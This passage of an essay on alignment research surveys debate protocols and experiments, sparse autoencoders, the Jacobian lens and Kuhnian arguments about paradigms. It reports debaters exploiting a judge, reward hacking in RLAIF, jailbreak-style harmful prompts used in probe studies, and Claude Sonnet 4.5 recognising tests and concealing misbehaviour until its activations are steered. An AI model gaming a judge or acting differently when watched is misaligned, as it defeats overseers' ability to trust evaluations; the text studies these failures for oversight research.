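An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, one randomly placed error gives each step only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong but always breaks the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

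When an argument is stable, training also needs fewer debates to get a useful signal. If each of five rounds has ten subclaims and Bob challenges them at random, as in the older recursive game, he catches a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With $\rho = 4$, the new protocol needs on the order of 1,000 debates.

If an argument is unstable, soundness still holds but completeness may not. Bob can spread his doubts over an honest chain of 1,000 steps as he did over the intervals, and Alice then gains only 0.001 by showing that one step is right. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, even ones that both debaters know are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to err. They suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for less precise ones, but they don't know whether the important questions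 can be divided this way.

In an online discussion of the protocol, Barnes admired the technical work but doubted that it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. The original problem was how to accept long honest arguments without also accepting dishonest ones that look the same, and a protocol that rejects both solves only half of that problem.

The proof also doesn't show that training would find a good estimator. It shows only that one exists, because it constructs Bob with an algorithm that needs the right answers as input. The guarantee concerns average payoffs, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and are co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

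### Experiments since 2020

Later experiments mostly tested whether debate makes judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises the early results. Julian Michael and colleagues had promising results with people in 2023. Two groups led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton also had promising results in 2024. They optimised the arguments of existing language models but did not train the models to debate. Ansh Radhakrishnan tried training debaters in 2023, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. The self-play paper was the first to report that training models to debate improved judges' accuracy.

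Recent studies have mainly used language models as judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent. The study used problems in code, logic and mathematics, and paired a stronger debater with a weaker judge, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, or Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge's capability was above a certain level. This fits the original theory, which requires a judge that can settle the final step.

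Training debaters is expensive, so *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* tests a cheaper substitute, which generates several answers and keeps the one that does best in debate. With ten answers to choose from, accuracy rose by 20 to 40 percent, but in some cases the debaters already learned to exploit the judge. Longer debates reduced this problem. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no detectable difference, which doesn't quite fit the theory that both sides improve by playing each other.

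In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a full training experiment at Google DeepMind that used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) on competition mathematics. When they trained one model to score well with a language-model judge, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When a second model criticised each solution, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Peak accuracy with debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's rewards alone and training on the correct answers.

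The critic did less well. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of its visible replies because longer ones fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. They acknowledge that this limit might also prevent some useful criticism. Another group trained debaters on competition mathematics and saw critics call a solution correct at first, then condemn it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

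In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test a prover-estimator game on long reasoning tasks. Their title refers to "incentive misalignment", although they took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions. In their game, competing provers argue before an estimator, while in the 2025 protocol the estimator is the prover's only opponent. Problems with their game are therefore weak evidence about the theorem, but they suggest that matching rewards to a theory may not be enough.

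### Could these experiments have detected obfuscation?

To detect an obfuscated argument, researchers need an honest debater who knows that a conclusion is wrong but can't find the error. Many debate experiments are badly suited to this. In the digit game, for example, the debaters can see the whole image and the judge can't, so an honest debater can find the pixel that exposes a lie. Irving and colleagues described this kind of design as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". It is convenient for testing judges, but it removes the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano found.

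Competition mathematics is a better test, because a critic can judge that an answer is likely wrong without locating the faulty line. But the critic can read the whole solution, and the solutions are probably short enough to check line by line. Obfuscation would lower accuracy in the Google DeepMind results, but so would a judge that accepts bad arguments too easily or a critic that doesn't search thoroughly for errors, and the 45 percent figure can't distinguish between these causes.

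In the same online discussion, a researcher who hoped to run more human experiments wrote that follow-up studies had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect the problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose judges are normally right 90 percent of the time, but only half the time in the 5 percent of debates that contain an obfuscated argument. Overall accuracy then falls from 90 to 88 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study would need about 3,800 debates with this rate of obfuscation and 3,800 with none. A study of that size is affordable with language models but not with carefully screened people.

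If the researchers instead chose questions on which every dishonest debater could obfuscate, they would be comparing 90 percent with 50 percent, and about 20 debates in each group would be enough. Better questions would therefore help far more than a larger budget, but someone has to invent them. One proposal is to ask whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a correct but unusual proof. The honest one would then have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural, and it isn't obvious what independent evidence could support that.

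Barnes would use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and test whether they reach the right answer very reliably. A study that tries only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, which pushes researchers towards short, shallow ones. Her approach would produce fewer data points, but each would be more likely to reveal a long argument with one hidden error.

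### Theory, experiments or both

Both sides can cite this history as support. Theorists suspected that bounded debaters might fail, but only human debates showed how easily people could exploit the weakness. Theorists then found a protocol that a dishonest prover can't reliably exploit, and replaced a vague worry about long arguments with a definition of stability. Experiments also supplied ideas. Barnes and Christiano adopted cross-examination to deal with ambiguous language, and it also extended the original complexity result to a larger class of problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later relied on cross-examination in their proofs for doubly efficient debate.

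The most useful next step is probably an experiment, because the value of the current theory depends on how often experts can give stable arguments for things they know. Barnes suspects that some honest debaters in her experiments could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Researchers could test this by asking physicists to defend answers they are sure of, first however they like and then with several independent arguments. If most of them succeed, the existing protocol might cover much of what people want to know, and effort would be the main limit on debate. If most fail, running more debates under the same rules would not help, and theorists would need a protocol that can safely accept unstable arguments.

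This experiment needs people because it concerns what they can explain to one another. Other parts of the agenda may need them less. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect language models to judge most debates during training, while people write the rules and audit the results. The critic that wrote in capital letters shows that these judges have serious weaknesses, but researchers can look for better rules without recruiting participants. Compute is likely to limit that work before a shortage of participants does.

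A theorist could still object that good results with today's debaters are weak evidence about stronger ones. Barnes notes that models might be better at obfuscation than people, so even if a group of physicists rarely managed it, a model trained over millions of debates might still learn to. Soundness is valuable here because it covers every strategy available to the prover, including ones no experimenter has seen. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable estimator exists, so experimenters would still have to find out whether training produces one.

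## Whether interpretability needs new concepts or more scale

Nobody has yet tested the debate agenda with ten times as many human debates, but interpretability researchers have come closer to that kind of test. By 2024, much of their field had focused on a single method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and had scaled it up from small models to commercial ones. Researchers disagree about what they learned. Some think SAEs are still too small or too crude. Others suspect that SAEs rest on a wrong assumption about how a model's internal computation divides up, in which case the field needs a better way to describe that computation.

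### Features, superposition and autoencoders

Each layer of a language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers. A feature is a property, such as "this text is in French", that the model represents as a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. This can work because only a few features are active at once.

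For example, two neurons can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction measures that feature. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative ones gives the right answer. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both still show up, but at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and the activation is zero.

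An SAE tries to undo the packing. It turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $\phi$ sets small and negative entries to zero, and training chooses the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$. The entries of $f$ are called latents. In one common version, training minimises

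$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. The SAE is trained without feature labels, so researchers, or a language model working for them, read the passages on which a latent fires and guess what it stands for. Researchers hope the latents match the features that the model under study uses, but nobody has a list of the true features to check them against.

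### The case for more compute

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. It had been unclear whether the method would work on anything larger than a small transformer. According to a 2026 version of the paper, the largest SAE had 34 million features and covered one middle layer of the model. The features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Researchers could also use the features to steer the model's behaviour.

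Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of the full set of features. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. This is clearly an effort-limited diagnosis, since the method exists and the next step is to run it at a larger scale.

Compute was probably also the main cause of the 2024 advance, since the same group already had the central concept and had published results on SAEs eight months earlier. Their estimate of what remained is less secure because it assumes a fixed stock of features for larger SAEs to find, and they wondered in passing whether counting features was the right approach.

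### What larger autoencoders delivered

Scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked in a narrow sense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that nothing broke when researchers applied SAEs to frontier models. Larger SAEs also picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error. But the remaining error was significant and showed no sign of disappearing.

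A simple model shows why these observations don't settle the matter. Suppose an SAE with $n$ latents fails to explain a share $u(n)$ of the activations, where

$$u(n) = u_\infty + c\,n^{-a}$$

Enough compute will eventually explain everything if $u_\infty$ is zero, but no amount will be enough if $u_\infty$ is higher than researchers can tolerate. Even if it is zero, the compute required could be impractical. With an invented exponent of $a = 0.1$, halving the second term takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many latents, so 34 million would become about 35 billion. An error that stays high as SAEs grow is therefore consistent with both cases. Nanda and colleagues add that they never knew how low the error had to be, or what a given error implied about an SAE's usefulness.

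A low reconstruction error may not mean that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. SAEs may recover more of the features in real activations, but the result gives reason to doubt reconstruction as a measure of progress.

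Scores for how interpretable the latents are can also mislead. In a March 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, describe an extreme case. In an SAE with 100,000 latents (an invented number), 96,000 might each detect one particular pair of words, while the other 4,000 do the reconstruction in a way nobody can interpret. The latents would look 96 percent interpretable on average, but a researcher looking at any given sentence would mostly see the uninterpretable ones. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it fires.

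### A test on harmful requests

The update's main experiment tested whether SAEs were useful for something other than interpretability, namely detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues trained on 4,046 prompts, combining harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contained. The key test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

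The researchers compared a baseline linear probe, which used the whole activation, with probes that could use only a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. They expected the SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few clean concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

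They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes scored less than 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. So the original SAEs were discarding information that mattered mostly in new situations, and a safety tool has to work in those situations.

SAEs did help reveal flaws in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two training datasets seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes. This helped the linear probes too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. Across many datasets, it also found no way to consistently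 improve a set of standard classifiers by adding SAEs.

SAEs have done better in other comparisons, such as one in which an Anthropic team found they had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the results are mixed because SAEs are less effective for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but especially good at revealing ones they don't. This fits the earlier examples, since harmful intent was a known concept and the question marks were a surprise.

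### Fixable flaws or the wrong concept

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak results, which imply different limits on progress. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, in which case better training might be enough. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts inside the model, so even a perfect SAE would fail the test. That would be a problem with the method itself, unless the concept is just fuzzy and depends on who labelled the data. Smith and colleagues guess that several explanations are true at once, and say it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

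Their list of SAE flaws includes feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate in cases that a more specific latent already covers. They refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, for further flaws, but doubt that all of the flaws can be fixed and aren't sure that a model has a single set of "true concepts" for an SAE to find. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) makes the similar but more cautious point that the limitations of SAEs may require researchers to rethink the basic units they use to describe a model's computation.

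But small changes have reduced some flaws. Matryoshka SAEs, which modestly change the training objective, seem to have substantially reduced feature absorption. Smith and colleagues themselves added a penalty for latents that fire too often, which largely eliminated those latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. Neither improvement relied on a new theory of what features are or on bigger SAEs. The 2025 results don't show whether the field needs many more such fixes or one large conceptual change.

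The team decided to give SAEs lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the Kantamneni study's researchers, says it is still reasonable to work on a more ambitious form of SAE if one has a promising direction, but asks people not to confuse this with thinking that today's SAEs are great.

### From full explanation to useful tools

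By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda and colleagues now start from a safety problem, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. They aim to learn within two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. On its existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then changed the model's activations by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best such direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

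Under this aim, interpretability looks mostly limited by effort, because there are plenty of problems on which nobody has properly tried the standard methods, and another researcher could start on one next week. Nanda and colleagues consider better methods a high priority, but they want researchers to look for them after simple methods have failed on a particular task. Progress also depended on having a suitable model to study. Researchers had theorised about models that recognise tests for years, but before 2025 they had seen only minor examples. More labour in 2022 couldn't have produced this experiment, because no model with the problem existed.

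Fully explaining a model is hard for other reasons. Features may be spread across several layers. If researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Models that work as agents also interact with tools over many steps, which makes the computation far more complicated to explain. Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that time and investment would overcome these obstacles, but they have been disappointed by progress so far. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

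### The reply from the ambitious side

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself. He compares full understanding to a proper debugger, which can show programmers that several of their assumptions were wrong. He also thinks people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may look very different from today's.

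Gao argues that the goal is precise enough to measure. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from a written explanation and checks whether the model still performs well. Another, causal scrubbing, checks whether a proposed circuit (a small set of components that is supposed to produce a behaviour) accounts for that behaviour. On the strictest versions of these tests, every existing technique scores zero. Gao takes this as a sign that researchers have plenty of room to improve before they need better tests, but a sceptic could take it as a sign that nobody has the right approach.

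His best evidence is a comparison of circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out a large part of the network. Gao's group can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and often needs only a day to understand the result.

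This advance needed both a new idea, which was to train models from scratch with sparse connections so that their circuits would be simple, and the compute to train them. It is unclear how much credit the explanatory method deserves, because the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model and the new ones come from models built to be easy to explain. Gao guesses that his group could extend the method to existing models. He hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as a step toward GPT-2.

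One commenter on the post called full human understanding unattainable because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. Someone who settles for a fairly robust answer is doing something close to pragmatic interpretability. Another commenter defended the ambitious programme, arguing that it should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, an agenda can look stuck today and still be limited mostly by effort. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that both camps are right about something important but also miss something.

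### Explaining very small models completely

Compute is no obstacle to explaining a tiny model, so tiny models are a good place to look for missing ideas. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which ARC had trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters, but did not succeed.

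ARC judges an explanation by how well it accounts for a model's accuracy, using the kind of mechanistic estimate its theoretical programme is built on. Its definition of "full understanding" is stricter. The total surprise in an explanation, measured in bits, should be no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model during training. One bit is the surprise of a coin flip, and the total includes the surprise from every check that could have come out differently and from whatever the explanation leaves unexplained.

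The smallest worked example has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000 tries. ARC checked the signs of all 10 parameters and whether 4 of them were larger than 1, which took 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in four regions of the input space took another 4. In two other regions, a pair of coefficients had to match to within 1 part in 2,048, which took about 22. Training plausibly needed this total of 40 bits to find such a precise model, so ARC counts the model as fully understood.

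The 32-parameter model was already too complicated to check purely case by case, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. But ARC could use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers. ARC worked out approximately what 5 of the neurons do. Some compute the largest number seen so far with one entry left out, which gives the second-largest number when the omitted entry is the largest. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that is 99 percent accurate, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the approximations add up to errors that ARC can't yet account for.

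More compute wouldn't help much here. ARC says that for most of its larger models, including this one, even matching random sampling at estimating accuracy would be a major breakthrough. It expects to need an algorithm that combines its two approaches. This is decent evidence that full explanation, in ARC's sense, is limited by ideas. It is weaker evidence that ideas limit progress on Gao's goal, since he might accept an explanation that ARC would call incomplete. Labour could also matter more than it seems, because ARC says the ambitious side of the field has underinvested in slightly complex models, and the successes on the smallest models came from careful analysis by people, with almost no compute.

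### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked which parts of an activation a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same position or later in the text, and averages the effect over a thousand prompts:

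$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Applying $J_\ell$ and then the model's usual final word-choosing step to an activation gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce. The averaging separates a general readiness to mention a concept from the concept's use in one particular context.

Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these word directions can capture. It typically accounts for a small share of the activation's variance and never more than 10 percent. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then swapped in the representation of another item before it answered. Swapping only the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent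 when they swapped the rest of the representation, which held about 93 percent of the variance. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

The lens owes more to a new concept than to compute, though the concept wasn't entirely new. Running a thousand prompts takes far less compute than Templeton and colleagues thought a full set of SAE features would need. The older logit lens skips $J_\ell$ and reads words directly off the intermediate activations, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably in earlier layers. Other researchers had already used Jacobians to study how models recall facts. Earlier work seems to have lacked a reason to average over contexts and a hypothesis to test, which came from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in neuroscience.

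Scale may still have been necessary. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to hold a concept in mind while copying unrelated text, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. A group limited to small models might have had the same idea and found little. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that others can use the lens without a frontier model, but it is a much weaker check on the workspace claim.

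This is an excellent result for the pragmatic aim. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model was being tested, and removing those representations could reveal bad behaviour that the model had concealed. For the ambitious aim, more than 90 percent of the variance remains unexplained, including much of what a model does. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. Anyone auditing a model with the lens therefore has to assume that a harmful plan would need the deliberate kind of reasoning that passes through the J-space.

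## Whether alignment research has a shared paradigm

Interpretability researchers disagree even about what they are trying to produce, since some want a full explanation of a model and others want a tool that works. People in the field often see disagreements like this as a sign that alignment research is preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers have no agreed problems, methods or standards for a solution. Some conclude that it must lack ideas more than effort. Spelled out, the argument is:

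1. Alignment researchers have no agreed problems or standards for a solution.
2. Without these, one group's work does not build on another's.
3. Extra labour therefore achieves little until someone has a founding idea that others can build on.

The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), whose account supports only part of this argument.

### Kuhn's account

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that most scientists do "normal science", which builds on past achievements that their community accepts as a foundation. He called such an achievement a paradigm if it drew a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and left them plenty of problems to solve.

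Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, and one sympathetic reader counted at least 22 uses. In a later postscript he distinguished two main meanings. An "exemplar" is a solved problem that researchers use as a model for solving others. A "disciplinary matrix" is everything members of a community share, including equations, models of how nature works, values (such as accuracy and simplicity) and exemplars.

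Physics students, for example, all learn that force equals mass times acceleration. But the law takes a different form for a falling object and for a pendulum:

$$mg = m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}, \qquad mg\sin\theta = -ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$$

Students learn to see these as the same kind of problem by working through examples rather than memorising the law. Researchers do something similar. Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's simpler ones, and Daniel Bernoulli then treated water flowing from a tank like Huygens's pendulum.

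Kuhn compared normal science to solving puzzles, which have solutions and rules about what counts as one. If someone mixes pieces from two jigsaws, the result may have no solution, so failing to solve it doesn't reflect the solver's skill. Kuhn thought the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution.

A paradigm also gives researchers a reason to persist. For much of the eighteenth century, scientists failed to derive the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some suggested changing the law of gravity. Most kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it successfully.

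Before a field has its first such paradigm, several schools compete. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Some saw attraction as fundamental and treated repulsion as a side effect, while others started from how electricity travels through conductors. Researchers could take little for granted, so they kept arguing about foundations. Benjamin Franklin's theory then explained nearly all the known effects about equally well, and the next generation could move on to more detailed work.

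### Do alignment researchers agree on problems and standards?

Alignment researchers agree more about problems than the first premise suggests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with setting a technical agenda of five problems, including scalable oversight and reward hacking. Even in agent foundations, a very theoretical area that studies what goals and agency are, researchers generally agree on a cluster of problems. They lack shared concepts and methods for solving them, according to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by a group in that area. The boundaries of the wider field are less settled. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers say they want to prevent harms from AI in general, but often treat work on some of those harms as marginal.

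The evidence for shared standards is weaker. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI researchers can measure progress on shared public benchmarks. Alignment researchers want to ensure that certain harms never occur, and the failures left by a 99.9 percent success rate, which would be excellent elsewhere, could include a catastrophe. Researchers who want worst-case guarantees and those who want empirical reliability mostly disagree about whether such a rate is good enough.

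Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher interested in how the field makes progress, describes an everyday symptom of its lack of a shared paradigm. He places a new alignment post mostly by the author's name and a few keywords, whereas a reader in complexity theory can place a new paper by the type of result it contains, such as a lower bound, without knowing who wrote it.

A mature field does not need agreement on everything. Nineteenth-century chemists used the same laws about how elements combine while disagreeing about whether atoms existed. Kuhn thought this was fine because how much a community needs to agree depends on what it is trying to do. At the moment, alignment researchers often disagree about how to judge particular results. If they agreed on that, they could similarly make progress together while still disagreeing about how a superintelligent system would think.

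### Does work accumulate without a paradigm?

Kuhn thought that in a field without a shared paradigm, progress is hard to find except within each school, and researchers collect many facts without knowing which ones matter. For example, early accounts of electricity almost never mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it, because the bounce looked mechanical. It later turned out to be electrical repulsion.

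However, he also wrote that the rival schools in optics all contributed significantly to the concepts and techniques that Newton drew on. Researchers who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it and invented the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Franklin's explanation of the jar then became the best argument for his theory. So work done before a field has a paradigm can accumulate, although researchers may not be able to tell which parts will last.

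This is a serious problem for the second premise. Debate researchers have also built on one another's work. For example, theorists adopted cross-examination from the human experiments. A weaker premise, that work accumulates within an alignment agenda but transfers poorly to others, is more plausible. Extra labour would then help the agenda that receives it, but it would help the field much less unless that agenda turned out to be right.

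### Soares on stacking and serial time

Nate Soares reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He says that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. His evidence is that skilled newcomers with their own vision tend to pursue new directions. For example, he sees no synergy between the research programmes of Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute. He thinks that adding another theorist, John Wentworth, speeds up neither programme.

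This impression is based on a few prominent people, a biased sample because researchers become prominent partly by starting their own agendas, and those who join someone else's are easier to overlook. ARC's researchers do seem to build on each other's work on estimators for random networks.

In Soares's toy model, researchers follow separate paths that would each take thirty years. If those times are fixed, the field needs thirty years whether it has two paths or fifty. But nobody knows in advance how long a path will take, so more paths raise the chance that one succeeds soon. Suppose each has an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding within ten years (an invented figure). The chance that at least one succeeds in that time is then 23 percent with five paths and 64 percent with twenty.

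The result depends heavily on how the times vary. At the other extreme from fixed times, success might be equally likely to come in any year, however long someone has already worked. If the average wait on one path were thirty years, ten researchers on independent paths would wait an average of three years for the first success, even if they never helped one another. Real research is probably somewhere in between, because insights are unpredictable but usually need some groundwork. The speedup also requires that the paths be truly different, unlike most entries in the ELK contest, and that other people can recognise a success, which is difficult without shared standards.

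Soares has a related argument about serial time, which extra people cannot shorten. Suppose that alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that people can do in parallel, while the other 100 are four chunks that each take 25 years. With $n$ people, where $n$ is at least four, the total time in years is roughly

$$T(n) = \max\left(25, \frac{1000}{n}\right)$$

In the model, twenty people would finish the agenda in 50 years and forty would finish it in 25, but four thousand would also need 25. Beyond forty people, progress is limited by time rather than labour. If advanced AI were 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal in the model because it would leave only 24 years, even if researchers got all 900 years of parallel work in exchange.

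He says his real view is more complicated, but he expects serial time to be a key resource. He thinks observing how current models behave is easy to divide among many people, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is much harder to divide. He doubts that a large team could have produced general relativity quickly without someone spending years alone with the problem. He also thinks that fields often develop around slightly bad concepts until a new generation knows enough to replace them, and that alignment might need several such rounds.

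Kuhn gives this some support, since he observed that new paradigms usually come from people who are young or new to a field. But the evidence doesn't establish how many rounds alignment needs, or that each must take decades. The 25 years in the toy model is an assumption, not an estimate from data. AI agents that could do conceptual work would ease this constraint if they thought faster than people, but adding more agents at human speed would not shorten a step that must happen in sequence.

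### Ngo's test for a founding idea

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes a test, based on the history of science, for recognizing the kind of founding idea that alignment may need. He thinks hard scientific problems are usually solved through compelling insights, and that someone who has made a breakthrough should be able to explain the main insight behind it. Listeners should easily see that the idea would be a major insight if it were true, even if they aren't convinced that it solves the problem. Einstein's claim that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes easily, and Ngo thinks the central ideas of Darwin and Shannon do too.

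Ngo considers some counterexamples. When Alan Turing first described his abstract computing machine, a reasonable listener might have wondered whether it was an important idea or just a complicated mess, especially before Turing had shown that it could do anything interesting. Physicists at first saw quantisation as a trick to make their equations work. Formal logic may be another case, because Ngo isn't sure anyone could have grasped its insights before seeing the formal systems in use.

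Ngo applies the test to several alignment proposals and finds none with an insight powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem. For a while he couldn't tell which part of ELK was supposed to handle the mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones. When he asked Christiano, Christiano mainly answered that this part might turn out to be easy, which Ngo strongly doubts. Christiano also suggested that the structure of explanations might supply the missing insight. ARC later pursued that suggestion, which is some evidence that Ngo had asked about the right gap.

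Ngo doesn't think that machine learning researchers' habit of trying things until something improves will work for alignment. In his view, the same optimisation that makes a system generally intelligent also pushes it towards misalignment. A proposal without a major insight is therefore more likely to have an unnoticed flaw than to be an exception to this pattern. He wants researchers to say which part of a proposal is meant to solve the hard part of the problem, or to admit that the proposal is meant only for a world in which alignment is fairly easy.

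Shimi objected that early versions of many great ideas would have failed the test. Scientists often reach an insight through mistaken models that they later discard, and the insight's importance can be obvious only once the theory is complete. Galileo, for instance, had to change what people meant by being at rest before a moving Earth made sense. Ngo liked this objection and said he mainly wanted people to distinguish a claimed solution from the best direction found so far. The test is therefore more useful for judging claims of success than for choosing what to fund. Shimi's objection also weakens the inference from "no proposal has a compelling insight" to "extra labour is useless", because producing the discarded models takes work.

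### Earning a paradigm or having several

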